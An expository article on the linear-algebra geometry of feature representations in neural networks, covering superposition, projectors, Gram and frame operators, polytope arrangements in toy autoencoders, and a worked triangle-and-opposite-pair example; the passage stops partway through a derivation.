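# Linear subspace geometry of concept representations in neural networks

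## Features, inner products, subspaces and projectors

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its output from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, try to find out which numbers or combinations of numbers correspond to properties of the input, such as a text being in French or a photograph containing a dog. Much of the field treats each such property as a direction in the space of all possible lists. Some of these directions are nearly parallel, others are perpendicular, and a group of related directions may lie in a plane perpendicular to all the rest. Linear subspace geometry describes these groupings. It uses a small amount of linear algebra, nearly all of which one can work through by hand in two dimensions.

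### Activation space and feature vectors

The values inside a layer with m units form a vector with m entries. All such vectors together make up the layer's activation space, and each input lands on one point of it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture of this space that most later work starts from. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture of a dog. Feature i has a vector W_i in activation space, its feature vector, and when the features are present to degrees x₁, x₂, …, x_n the activation is the weighted sum

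h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_nW_n.

If the feature vectors are the columns of a matrix W, this sum can be written as h = Wx. The activation h is linear in x, but the network may compute each x_i as a highly nonlinear function of the input. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) gives the example of the word "Paris", whose activation could be a sum of vectors for "France", "capital cities" and "art", with no contribution from "baseball".

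The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that features are directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is hard to refute, and whether a feature appears linear can depend heavily on how it is defined. The survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which classify a property using a weighted sum of the activations, could tell black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% at telling "my" stones from "yours".

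Because a circle lies in a plane, the circular representation of the days of the week is compatible with one subspace per group of features, even though it is evidence against one direction per feature.

### Superposition and interference

The inner product of two vectors, written a·b, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For vectors of length 1 it is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal), −1 if they are opposite. The simplest way to read feature i off an activation is to take the inner product with its own vector, which gives

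W_i·h = ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j.

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, the effect of the other features on the readout of feature i, and W_i·W_j is how much feature j contributes per unit of its value. Orthogonal feature vectors do not interfere. But an m-dimensional space has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, and a network may need to represent many more properties than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

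Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of three features in two dimensions. Put three vectors of length 1 in the plane at 120° to one another:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Every pair of feature vectors has inner product −½. If only feature 1 is active, with value t > 0, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0, the correct values. Three features therefore fit in two dimensions without error, provided that only one is active at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, and after the ReLU both features are recovered at half their true value. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and h = 0. An input with no active features also gives h = 0, so no decoder can distinguish the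 two cases.

Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Two independent features that each occur on one input in a hundred will occur together on one in ten thousand. Superposition also works better in higher dimensions. In the plane, no three unit vectors can have a smaller total of squared inner products than the triangle, by a bound that Shi and colleagues review. But the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so in a space of many dimensions the interference between any one pair can be small.

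Definitions of superposition differ slightly. Elhage and colleagues' test is that the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. Read literally, this includes a layer that drops a feature by giving it the zero vector. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, instead require that each feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and that some decoder recovers all of them to within a chosen tolerance. Both definitions concern feature vectors rather than individual neurons. If two orthogonal feature vectors lie at 45° to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, but the features do not interfere with each other.

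Small trained networks show superposition, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that for large language models it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Interference can sometimes be useful. Prieto and colleagues found that words that tend to occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", can help to reconstruct each other.

### Subspaces and projectors

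The span of a set of vectors contains every vector one can get by adding multiples of them. One nonzero vector spans a line through the origin, and two that are not parallel span a plane. Lines and planes through the origin, and their higher-dimensional analogues, are subspaces. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the span of its columns. For the triangle above, W has three columns and rank 2.

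Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is orthogonal to every vector in the other, like the floor of a room and a vertical line. If one group of feature vectors lies in the floor and another lies along the vertical line, every inner product between the groups is zero. Features can then interfere with others in their own group but not with those in the other group. This is the main reason subspaces matter in a theory of interference.

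A projector is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside a given subspace and removes the rest. Take the line through (1, 1) in the plane. The vector of length 1 along it is u = (1, 1)/√2. For any v, the inner product u·v measures how far v extends along the line, and multiplying u by that number gives the part of v that lies on the line. In matrix form the whole operation is

```
P = uuᵀ =   1/2   1/2
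            1/2   1/2
```

This matrix maps (3, 1) to (2, 2). It removes (1, −1), which is orthogonal to (1, 1). Applying the matrix again leaves (2, 2) unchanged. A second application never changes the result, whatever the starting vector, because each entry of P² is ½·½ + ½·½ = ½, so P² = P. The matrix is also symmetric, and these two properties together define a projector. The projector onto a subspace of more dimensions is the sum of the matrices uuᵀ for a set of mutually orthogonal unit vectors u that span it.

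An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with a given eigenvalue, together with the zero vector, form a subspace called an eigenspace. For the projector above, (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. A projector's eigenvalues can only be 0 or 1, because P² = P implies λ² = λ. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 are exactly the nonzero vectors in the subspace it projects onto.

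The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a symmetric matrix, it equals the sum of the eigenvalues, with each counted once per dimension of its eigenspace. A projector is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are 1 on the subspace and 0 on the orthogonal complement, so its trace is the dimension of the subspace. Here the trace is ½ + ½ = 1, the dimension of a line.

### The Gram matrix and the frame operator

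The Gram matrix M = WᵀW contains the inner products of all pairs of features, with W_i·W_j in row i and column j. The frame operator F = WWᵀ is the sum of W_iW_iᵀ over all features. With n features in m dimensions, M is n by n and F is m by m.

Take another arrangement of three features in the plane, which Elhage and colleagues also consider: W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1, 0) and W₃ = (0, 1). Features 1 and 2 share the horizontal line as an opposite pair, and feature 3 has the vertical line to itself. Here is M for two orderings of the same features:

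```
order 1, 2, 3         order 1, 3, 2

 1  -1   0             1   0  -1
-1   1   0             0   1   0
 0   0   1            -1   0   1
```

In the first ordering the pair shows up as a block in the top left corner. In the second the same numbers are there but the block has gone. With three features the eye can repair this; with ten thousand columns in no particular order it cannot. The frame operator is the same for both orderings, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms:

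```
F =   2   0
      0   1
```

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, build their theory on F for this reason. Reordering the features replaces W by WΠ, where Π is a permutation matrix. Then M becomes ΠᵀMΠ, while F becomes WΠΠᵀWᵀ, which equals F. They call the result basis-invariant, though rotating activation space does turn the eigenspaces of F, along with everything else in that space, while leaving M unchanged. The eigenvalues stay the same under both changes.

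M and F have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If Mx = λx with λ not zero, then F(Wx) = W(WᵀW)x = λ(Wx), so Wx is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications* (2015) includes this standard result from frame theory, the branch of mathematics from which F takes its name. In the example, M has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0, and F has 2 and 1. The extra zero belongs to the combination (1, 1, 0), in which features 1 and 2 are equally active and cancel, as the three features of the triangle did.

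Because F is symmetric, its eigenspaces are orthogonal to one another, and F is the sum of the projectors onto them, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. Here

F = 2·P_horizontal + 1·P_vertical.

The general form, F = Σ λ_k P_k, is the projector model. Here each coefficient is the number of features in its dimension, with two sharing the horizontal dimension and one alone in the vertical dimension. F and M both have trace 3, the total squared length of the three feature vectors.

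### Why features share dimensions

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons a network might represent several features in the same few dimensions. The sharing can be incidental. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" rarely appear in the same text, so a network can use the same dimensions for both and rely on context to tell them apart. The features are unrelated, and someone interpreting the network would want to separate them. The sharing can also be structural, when the relations between the features are themselves worth representing. The days of the week have a cyclic order, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday, and a common subspace can represent that order. Splitting the days into seven unrelated directions would lose it.

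An earlier paper, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), explains why incidental sharing does little harm. It distinguishes alternating interference, where an active feature disturbs the readout of an absent one, from simultaneous interference, where both features are active at once. Small networks tolerate a lot of alternating interference but avoid simultaneous interference. Simultaneous interference never arises between mutually exclusive features, such as particular word sequences at a given position.

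The distinction is useful, but it cannot be determined from M or F alone. To illustrate structural sharing, Ivanov and colleagues use features for rock, paper and scissors that form a triangle in a plane, because each move beats one of the others and loses to the third. Yet Elhage and colleagues' small networks also produced triangles, from synthetic features that were independent by construction. The two triangles have the same inner products and the same frame operator up to a rotation. Telling the two kinds of sharing apart requires evidence from outside W, such as how often the features occur together or whether later layers use the arrangement. Both reasons for sharing may also apply at once. The days of the week, for example, are mutually exclusive as well as related, because a word that means Monday does not mean Tuesday.

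### Two meanings of "concept subspace"

In the theory of Ivanov and colleagues, the subspace for a group of features is the span of those features' vectors. This subspace and the eigenspaces of F depend only on the weights W, so computing them requires no data. Researchers can inspect W directly in a small network built for the purpose. In a language model, the feature vectors are unknown, so researchers must first estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Any errors in the dictionary carry over to F.

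The other meaning is based on labels. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as a variable with a set of possible values, such as a person's profession. The aim is to find a subspace of the activations from which a classifier can recover the value. This requires labelled examples and an estimation method, but no list of features. The subspace also need not be unique. When the language model BERT processed biographies, two estimation methods found different subspaces for gender in its activations, and each preserved gender information as well as the full activation space did. After the subspace found by one of the methods was removed, a classifier could still recover much of that information from what remained.

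The two approaches share some vocabulary but do not always use it in the same sense. Naowarat and colleagues use "interference" to mean the damage that erasing one concept does to another, measured by a classifier's error rate, rather than an inner product. One of their estimators, the concept-erasure method LEACE, uses a matrix P that satisfies P² = P but is not always symmetric. A non-symmetric P still maps every vector into the chosen subspace, but the part it removes need not be orthogonal to the part it keeps.

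## Features in separate subspaces in small trained models

Elhage and colleagues first observed features in separate subspaces in 2022, in networks small enough to inspect by eye. They had trained the networks on artificial data to see whether superposition would occur. It did, and the feature vectors also formed small groups, each in a subspace orthogonal to the others, although the training objective contained no term for subspaces.

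### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrower layer. This one has n inputs, one per feature, and a hidden layer of m units, with m smaller than n. The hidden values are h = Wx, and the output is

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The same matrix W encodes and decodes, so each feature has one vector. The bias b adds a constant to each output. A positive bias lets the model output the average value of a feature that has no vector, and a negative bias lets the ReLU remove small amounts of interference.

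Each input x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance weight I_i, and training minimises the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)².

It helps to see first what happens without the ReLU. For a linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)².

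The first sum falls as more features get vectors of full length, and the second is the loss from interference. Representing more than m features never lowers the linear network's total loss, so it keeps the m most important ones and drops the rest.

The ReLU changes the second sum. On inputs where one feature is active, with value 1, the interference cost becomes

Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)².

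With a bias of zero, a pair of features with a negative inner product now adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias also removes the loss from small positive interference. The sparser the features are, the more this helps.

The smallest case has two features in one dimension, with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both outputs are correct when at most one feature is active, but at least one output is wrong when both features are active.

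How the trained network represented five features of differing importance in two dimensions depended on how sparse the inputs were. On dense inputs, it represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features, as two opposite pairs on perpendicular lines. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, as a pentagon.

### Fractional dimensionality

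To study the shapes on their own, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 features the same importance and the same sparsity, S, and varied S in a model with 30 hidden dimensions. A represented feature had a vector of length about 1 and an unrepresented one a vector of length about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing 30 by that sum gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature. This average stayed close to ½ over a wide range of sparsity, rather than falling smoothly as the features became sparser. In that range, the features were in opposite pairs.

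An average can hide a mixture, so they also defined a measure for each single feature, its fractional dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)².

The sum includes j = i. A unit vector orthogonal to all the others has D_i = 1, a dimension to itself. In an opposite pair, the sum is 1 + 1, so D_i = ½. In the triangle from the previous section, the inner products are −½, so D_i = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. A feature with no vector is assigned D_i = 0.

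When they plotted D_i for every feature at every sparsity level, the points gathered along a few horizontal lines. Each line belonged to a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D_i | Inner products between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ | −⅓ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ | −½ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ | both signs |

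(A square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45°.) In each row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, and symmetry makes it the same for every feature in the shape. Features in orthogonal subspaces add nothing to the sum in the denominator, so D_i depends only on the shape that feature i belongs to, however many other features the network represents. A few small shapes therefore produce only a few values of D_i. If the network had spread its features evenly over all 30 dimensions, every D_i would have been 30 divided by the number of represented features, and would have changed with that number.

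### Shapes in orthogonal subspaces

Several of the shapes also appear in the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how mutually repelling electrons settle on a sphere. They resemble each other because, if the represented features all have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimising the loss on inputs with one active feature amounts to placing points on a sphere to keep a certain repulsion between them low.

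But the best evidence for separate subspaces is a mismatch with the Thomson problem. Five electrons settle at the corners of a triangular bipyramid, which has three points around the equator and one at each pole. If five features shared three dimensions equally, each would have D_i = ⅗. The plot had no line at ⅗, but it had points at ⅔ and ½, the values for a triangle and an opposite pair. The equator is a triangle in a plane, and the poles are an opposite pair on the line perpendicular to that plane, so neither group interferes with the other.

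This construction, which geometers call a tegum product, places two or more shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces around a common centre. A pentagonal bipyramid is the tegum product of a pentagon and an opposite pair, and its features had D_i values of ⅖ and ½ instead of the 3/7 that equal sharing would give. An octahedron is the product of three opposite pairs, but it doesn't help as evidence because equal sharing would also give 3/6 = ½. Tegum products also suggest why three-dimensional solutions appeared in a 30-dimensional space, since the large arrangement may be a product of pieces with one, two or three dimensions each. In the triangular bipyramid, the D_i add up to 3 × ⅔ + 2 × ½ = 3, the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the total matched the number of dimensions whenever the features seemed efficiently packed, and Ivanov and colleagues later checked this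 in 3,200 training runs and based a theorem on it.

The result is easy to reproduce. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots of D_i, according to a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. Two of the original group added that the shapes were often cleaner when more features competed for space and training ran longer. But they called some of the structure "too elegant to be true" and thought it was at least partly peculiar to this network.

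Real shapes are also less exact than those in the table. In the lectures *Validating Superpositions in Neural Networks*, the geometer Pfeifle (2022) summarized the paper's claim as "features come in direct sums" and tried to recover the subspaces automatically. The method computes the projector onto the span of each small set of feature vectors, then clusters the projectors. It worked for two polygons in orthogonal planes when the added noise stayed within each plane, but became numerically unstable when the noise also pushed vectors out of their planes, as one would expect in a trained network.

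When features are unequal, the shape they form distorts gradually, then changes abruptly once the inequality is large enough. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active on 5% of inputs, the five formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushed its neighbours away, and making it rarer let them move closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with the rare feature dropped. Near such switches, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network, often got stuck in the wrong shape, so they trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

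### Correlated and anticorrelated features

The features described so far were independent. Elhage and colleagues also built sets of correlated features, which are always active together, like fur, ears and eyes in a picture of an animal. In their sets of anticorrelated features, at most one feature is active at a time.

When two pairs of features were represented in two dimensions, training placed the members of each pair at right angles if they were correlated and opposite one another if they were anticorrelated. Both results follow from the way opposite vectors cancel when both features are active, so the opposite arrangement works for features that never occur together and fails for features that always do.

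Three correlated pairs do not fit into two dimensions with every pair at right angles, and the six vectors instead formed a hexagon with the two features in each pair next to each other. Each feature then increases the other's readout, which does limited harm because both should be nonzero anyway. Six independent features do not form a hexagon in this network.

As the features in these three pairs became more frequent, the two features in a pair began to merge. The network kept one vector for their sum, (a + b)/√2, instead of separate vectors for a and b, and lost their difference. No pair had merged when features were active on up to about 5% of inputs. One pair had merged between 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three from 25%. Above 50%, the solution was close to principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which data vary most.

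A larger run used a network with ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features each. The feature vectors within each set were nearly orthogonal, so an input that activated only one set caused almost no interference, even though the network represented twice as many features as it had dimensions.

In these experiments, the ten correlated features spread across the whole space, while the features that shared a line seldom or never occurred together. Features that share a subspace therefore need not occur together in the data. However, these correlations are all-or-nothing, and later experiments with more realistic ones complicate the pattern.

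### Why split the space at all?

*Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes an explanation for why a network would confine five features to one plane when it could also spread them across the other 28 dimensions. The explanation is based on a tradeoff between the number of overlaps among features and the size of those overlaps.

Take n feature vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and divide the space into k orthogonal subspaces. Each subspace then has d/k dimensions and holds n/k vectors. Pairs in different subspaces are exactly orthogonal. That leaves about n²/2k pairs that share a subspace. If a typical pair of these has cosine ε, and a pair with cosine ε adds ℓ(ε) to the loss, then

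L ≈ n² ℓ(ε) / 2k.

A larger k means fewer interfering pairs but a higher ε, because a low-dimensional space has less room for nearly orthogonal vectors. The best k depends on how steeply ℓ rises with ε. Jermyn measures this steepness by a number α, which is the exponent if ℓ(ε) = ε^α. When α is near zero, a small overlap adds almost as much to the loss as a large one, so many small subspaces are better because they leave fewer overlapping pairs. When α is large, the largest overlaps dominate the loss, so a single large space is better.

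To find the best k, Jermyn needed ε as a function of k. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem on fitting nearly orthogonal vectors into a space, gives approximately

ε = ε₀ √( ln(n/k) / (d/k) ),

where ε₀ is a constant. Putting this into the loss and setting the derivative to zero produced k = n·e^{α/(2−α)} for α below 2. A reader, Aryan Bhatt, pointed out that this k increases with α, when the whole argument was that steeper losses call for fewer subspaces. There is a further sign of trouble. For every α between 0 and 2 the formula gives a k larger than n, which would mean more subspaces than features.

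Jermyn traced the error to the approximation for ε, which holds only when ε is small. The fuller condition in the lemma is

ε²/2 − ε³/3 ≥ 4 ln(n/k) / (d/k).

The cubic term makes interference grow much faster as ε approaches 1, where crowding matters. With that term included, the best k has no simple formula, so Jermyn computed the loss numerically for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. For each value of α tried up to 2, the loss was lowest at an intermediate k, and that k fell as α rose. When α was slightly above 2, the intermediate minimum disappeared and one undivided space was best.

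The argument therefore holds qualitatively, but its formula is wrong. The corrected calculation also applies only to large subspaces. With these values of n and d, no ε satisfies the condition once k exceeds about 55, so the smallest subspaces it can describe have around 180 dimensions and 1,800 features each. These are much larger than a plane with three features arranged in a triangle.

The change near α = 2 has a simpler explanation that does not need the lemma. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the sum of all squared inner products (counting each vector with itself) is at least n²/d. In a space split into k subspaces, each subspace contributes at least (n/k)²/(d/k) = n²/(kd), and these contributions again add up to n²/d. If the loss is the plain sum of squares, splitting therefore does not change its minimum. The arrangement only determines whether that total consists of a few large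 overlaps or many small ones. A loss steeper than the square favours many small overlaps, and a gentler loss favours a few large ones.

Applying this to the trained networks, Jermyn argued that when features are very sparse, negative biases erase small overlaps, so only the large ones matter and α is effectively high. With denser features, many overlaps add up on every input, and their average matters more. Subspaces should therefore grow as features become sparser. This fits the step from opposite pairs to pentagons and square antiprisms. It fits less well with triangles and tetrahedra, which need more dimensions than a pair but hold fewer features per dimension, so one would expect them at lower sparsity than pairs.

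### Orthogonality without a partition

Commenting on Jermyn's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda accepted the tradeoff between few large overlaps and many small ones. But he noted that Jermyn had compared partitioning the space only with having no structure at all. This left open why the orthogonal pairs should come from separate subspaces, even if a loss rewards exact orthogonality.

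Jermyn first replied that dot products of exactly zero between features require separate subspaces. Nanda gave a counterexample of eight vectors in a plane, spaced 45° apart. Each is orthogonal to two others, but the vectors can't be divided into mutually orthogonal groups because each is also at 45° to its neighbours. More generally, two full sets of orthogonal vectors can share a space at an arbitrary angle to each other. Elhage and colleagues' run with two correlated sets of ten features shows that training can produce two sets of nearly orthogonal vectors in one space, at least when the data favour it.

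Jermyn conceded the point and compared the two designs by counting orthogonal pairs of features. With each pair counted in both orders, a partition of n features into k subspaces has n²(1 − 1/k) orthogonal pairs, while overlapping sets of d orthogonal vectors have about nd. The partition has more whenever d is smaller than n(1 − 1/k), which is usually true when there are many more features than dimensions. Jermyn noted that some third arrangement might do better than both.

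The number of orthogonal pairs also cannot be all that matters, because an arrangement with more of them can make features harder to tell apart. Dividing Nanda's plane into two perpendicular lines with four vectors each would double the number of orthogonal pairs from 8 to 16 (here counting each pair once). But each line has only two directions, so at least two of its features would have to point the same way, and no decoder could distinguish them by direction.

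The sign of the overlap better explains some of the shapes. Jermyn's estimate of ε treats inner products of −½ and +½ alike, but the toy network's ReLU removes the interference from a negative inner product when only one feature is active. Alfakih (2019), in *On Theorems of Šiňajová, Rankin and Kuperberg Concerning Spherical Point Configurations*, gives a short proof of a theorem by Włodzimierz Kuperberg about vectors with no positive inner products. If p unit vectors in r dimensions meet this condition, and p is between r + 2 and 2r, the space must split into p − r orthogonal subspaces, each holding one more vector than it has dimensions. Five vectors in three dimensions must therefore form a pair on a line and a group of three in the perpendicular plane, as in the triangular bipyramid.

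The proof uses the Gram matrix M, written as M = I − Δ, where I is the identity matrix. Δ has no negative entries, because no inner product is positive. The p vectors span only r dimensions, so M has the eigenvalue 0 with multiplicity p − r, and Δ has 1 as its largest eigenvalue with the same multiplicity. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix without negative entries can have a repeated largest eigenvalue only if some reordering of its rows and columns splits it into separate blocks. The zeros between the blocks correspond to orthogonal pairs of vectors. The theorem being proved does not apply to Nanda's eight vectors, because neighbours at 45° have a positive inner product.

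The theorem does not determine which groups form or whether they are regular. Forty-five features in 30 dimensions need 15 subspaces, which could hold 15 triangles, or seven tetrahedra, seven opposite pairs and one triangle. *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* (2024) notes that for between r + 1 and 2r points in r dimensions, the best arrangement is not unique when judged by its closest pair. With zero biases, all such arrangements have the same loss from interference on inputs with one active feature, so only inputs with several active features can favor one arrangement over another. Regularity comes from a further condition. Under the same ban on positive inner products, *Majorization and minimal energy on spheres* (2020) finds that the optimal sets for its energy function consist of mutually orthogonal regular simplices, the family that includes the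 opposite pair, the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron.

Those are the three shapes in the table with D_i of ½ or more. The pentagon and the square antiprism have more than two features per dimension, so some positive inner products are unavoidable and the theorem no longer applies. Elhage and colleagues found that the network used slightly negative biases and slightly longer vectors for the pentagon. No comparable proof shows why such shapes should also sit in separate subspaces, and Jermyn's trade-off remains the main explanation.

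### Larger versions of the same network

The shapes may also depend on the numbers of active features and dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) describes training the same kind of autoencoder with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, only some of the features had vectors of appreciable length. Above a critical width, all of them did, and the loss then fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. Guo and colleagues associate the polytopes with having few active features and few dimensions.

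Their theory treats the interference on each feature as noise with a bell-shaped distribution, produced by many small overlaps whose average square is close to 1/m, and it does not divide the features into subspaces. Its predictions for the loss and the number of represented features were close to the measured values. If the features had been in opposite pairs, most of them would have received no interference on most inputs, and the distribution would not have been bell-shaped. The agreement is therefore indirect evidence that the vectors were spread across the whole space.

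Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, describe a similar pattern in several earlier experiments with many features and very sparse inputs. In some of them, the learned vectors resembled an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair has the same absolute inner product and the largest overlap is as small as possible. When there are more features than dimensions, this value is not zero, so no two features are orthogonal and they all form a single cluster. This is k = 1 in Jermyn's terms, the expected result when only the largest overlaps matter.

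## A worked projector model of a triangle and an opposite pair

The triangular bipyramid that appeared in the networks of Elhage and colleagues has five feature vectors in three dimensions, few enough to work through by hand. Ivanov and colleagues use the same arrangement as their running example. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle, and heads and tails are opposite vectors on the line perpendicular to its plane. The coin flip is unrelated to the game, so the example puts the two in orthogonal subspaces. Ivanov and colleagues chose the vectors themselves, so the example illustrates the algebra but is not evidence about what networks learn.

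### The Gram matrix and its blocks

The five feature vectors are the columns of W:

```
       rock   paper   scissors   heads   tails

W =     1/2     1/2      -1         0       0
       √3/2   -√3/2       0         0       0
         0       0        0         1      -1
```

The entry of M = WᵀW for rock and paper is ½·½ − (√3/2)·(√3/2) = ¼ − ¾ = −½, and the other two pairs in the triangle give the same value. Heads and tails have inner product −1. The inner product of any triangle vector with any coin vector is zero, because the triangle's vectors have a zero in the third coordinate and the coin's have zeros in the first two.

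```
M =          rock   paper   scissors   heads   tails

rock           1    -1/2     -1/2        0       0
paper        -1/2     1      -1/2        0       0
scissors     -1/2   -1/2       1         0       0
heads          0      0        0         1      -1
tails          0      0        0        -1       1
```

The triangle occupies a 3-by-3 block in the top left corner and the pair a 2-by-2 block in the bottom right. As in the smaller example earlier, reordering the features hides the blocks. In the order heads, rock, scissors, tails, paper, the same inner products give

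```
  1      0      0     -1      0
  0      1    -1/2     0    -1/2
  0    -1/2     1      0    -1/2
 -1      0      0      1      0
  0    -1/2   -1/2     0      1
```

The clusters can still be recovered by following the nonzero entries from one feature to the next. Starting from the first feature leads only to the fourth, and starting from the second leads to the third and fifth. A computer could do the same for ten thousand features if the inner products between clusters were exactly zero. In a trained network they are usually only close to zero, so chains of tiny entries can connect every feature to every other unless one chooses a cut-off and ignores entries of smaller magnitude.

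### The frame operator and its two coefficients

The entries of F = WWᵀ are the inner products of the rows of W. The first row with itself gives ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 3/2, the second gives ¾ + ¾ = 3/2, and the third gives 1 + 1 = 2. Any two different rows give zero. For the first and second, the products are √3/4 and −√3/4, which cancel. So

```
F =   3/2    0     0
       0    3/2    0
       0     0     2
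```

and this is the same for every order of the columns. The projector onto the triangle's plane keeps the first two coordinates, and the projector onto the pair's line keeps the third. Therefore

F = (3/2) P_triangle + 2 P_pair.

The coefficients are easier to interpret if one follows F as it acts on a vector. For any activation h,

Fh = Σ_i (W_i·h) W_i.

F reads every feature from h, then builds a new activation with those readouts as the feature values. If h is the rock vector, the readouts are 1 for rock, −½ each for paper and scissors, and 0 for heads and tails. The new activation is W_rock − ½(W_paper + W_scissors), which equals (3/2)W_rock because W_paper + W_scissors = −W_rock. If h is the heads vector, the readouts are 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the new activation is W_heads − W_tails = 2W_heads. F therefore stretches vectors in the triangle's plane by a factor of 3/2 and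 vectors on the coin's line by a factor of 2.

A tight frame is a set of vectors whose frame operator scales every vector in their span by the same factor. The triangle is a standard example, and Aceska and Kaczanowski (2022) also compute its factor as 3/2 in *Cross-Frame Potential*. Dividing by this factor recovers the original vector, so h = (2/3) Σ_i (W_i·h) W_i for every h in the plane. Ivanitskiy and colleagues say tight frames are desirable because of this simple reconstruction. It recovers the activation h, but not the feature values that produced it.

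If a cluster is known to be tight, its coefficient also follows from the trace, without computing F. Let F_C be the sum of W_iW_iᵀ over the features in cluster C, and let d_C be the dimension of the subspace they span. Tightness gives F_C = λ_C P_C. The trace of a projector is the dimension of its subspace, so the right-hand side has trace λ_C d_C. On the left, the diagonal entries of W_iW_iᵀ are the squares of the entries of W_i, so its trace is ‖W_i‖². Equating the two gives

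Σ_{i in C} ‖W_i‖² = λ_C d_C.

The triangle gives 3 = 2λ, so λ = 3/2, and the opposite pair gives 2 = 1·λ, so λ = 2. *Connections Between Frames with Rational Eigensteps and Semistandard Young Tableaux* (King and Schnoor, 2025) gives the constant as nw/d for any tight frame of n vectors in d dimensions, each with squared length w. For unit vectors this is n/d, the number of features per dimension.

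You cannot tell from the trace alone that a cluster is tight. One of Aceska and Kaczanowski's examples consists of the vectors (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Their squared lengths add up to 5, or 2.5 per dimension. But their frame operator stretches horizontal vectors by a factor of 2 and vertical ones by a factor of 3, so 2.5 is the average of two different eigenvalues.

F is diagonal in the five-feature example because the plane and the line coincide with the coordinate axes. Suppose a rotation of activation space moves the coin's line to the direction (1, 0, 1) and carries the triangle's plane with it. M does not change, but F becomes

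```
F =   7/4    0    1/4
       0    3/2    0
      1/4    0    7/4
```

The coefficients are no longer on the diagonal, so we find them by computing the eigenvalues. The vector (1, 0, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 7/4 + 1/4 = 2. The vectors (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0) both have eigenvalue 3/2 and span the triangle's plane.

### From the eigenspaces of M to those of F

M and F act on different spaces. M acts on lists of five feature values, and F acts on activations with three entries. Yet M breaks up in the same way as F, with the same coefficients. Write I for the identity matrix and J for the matrix whose entries are all 1. The triangle's block of M is

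(3/2)(I − J/3).

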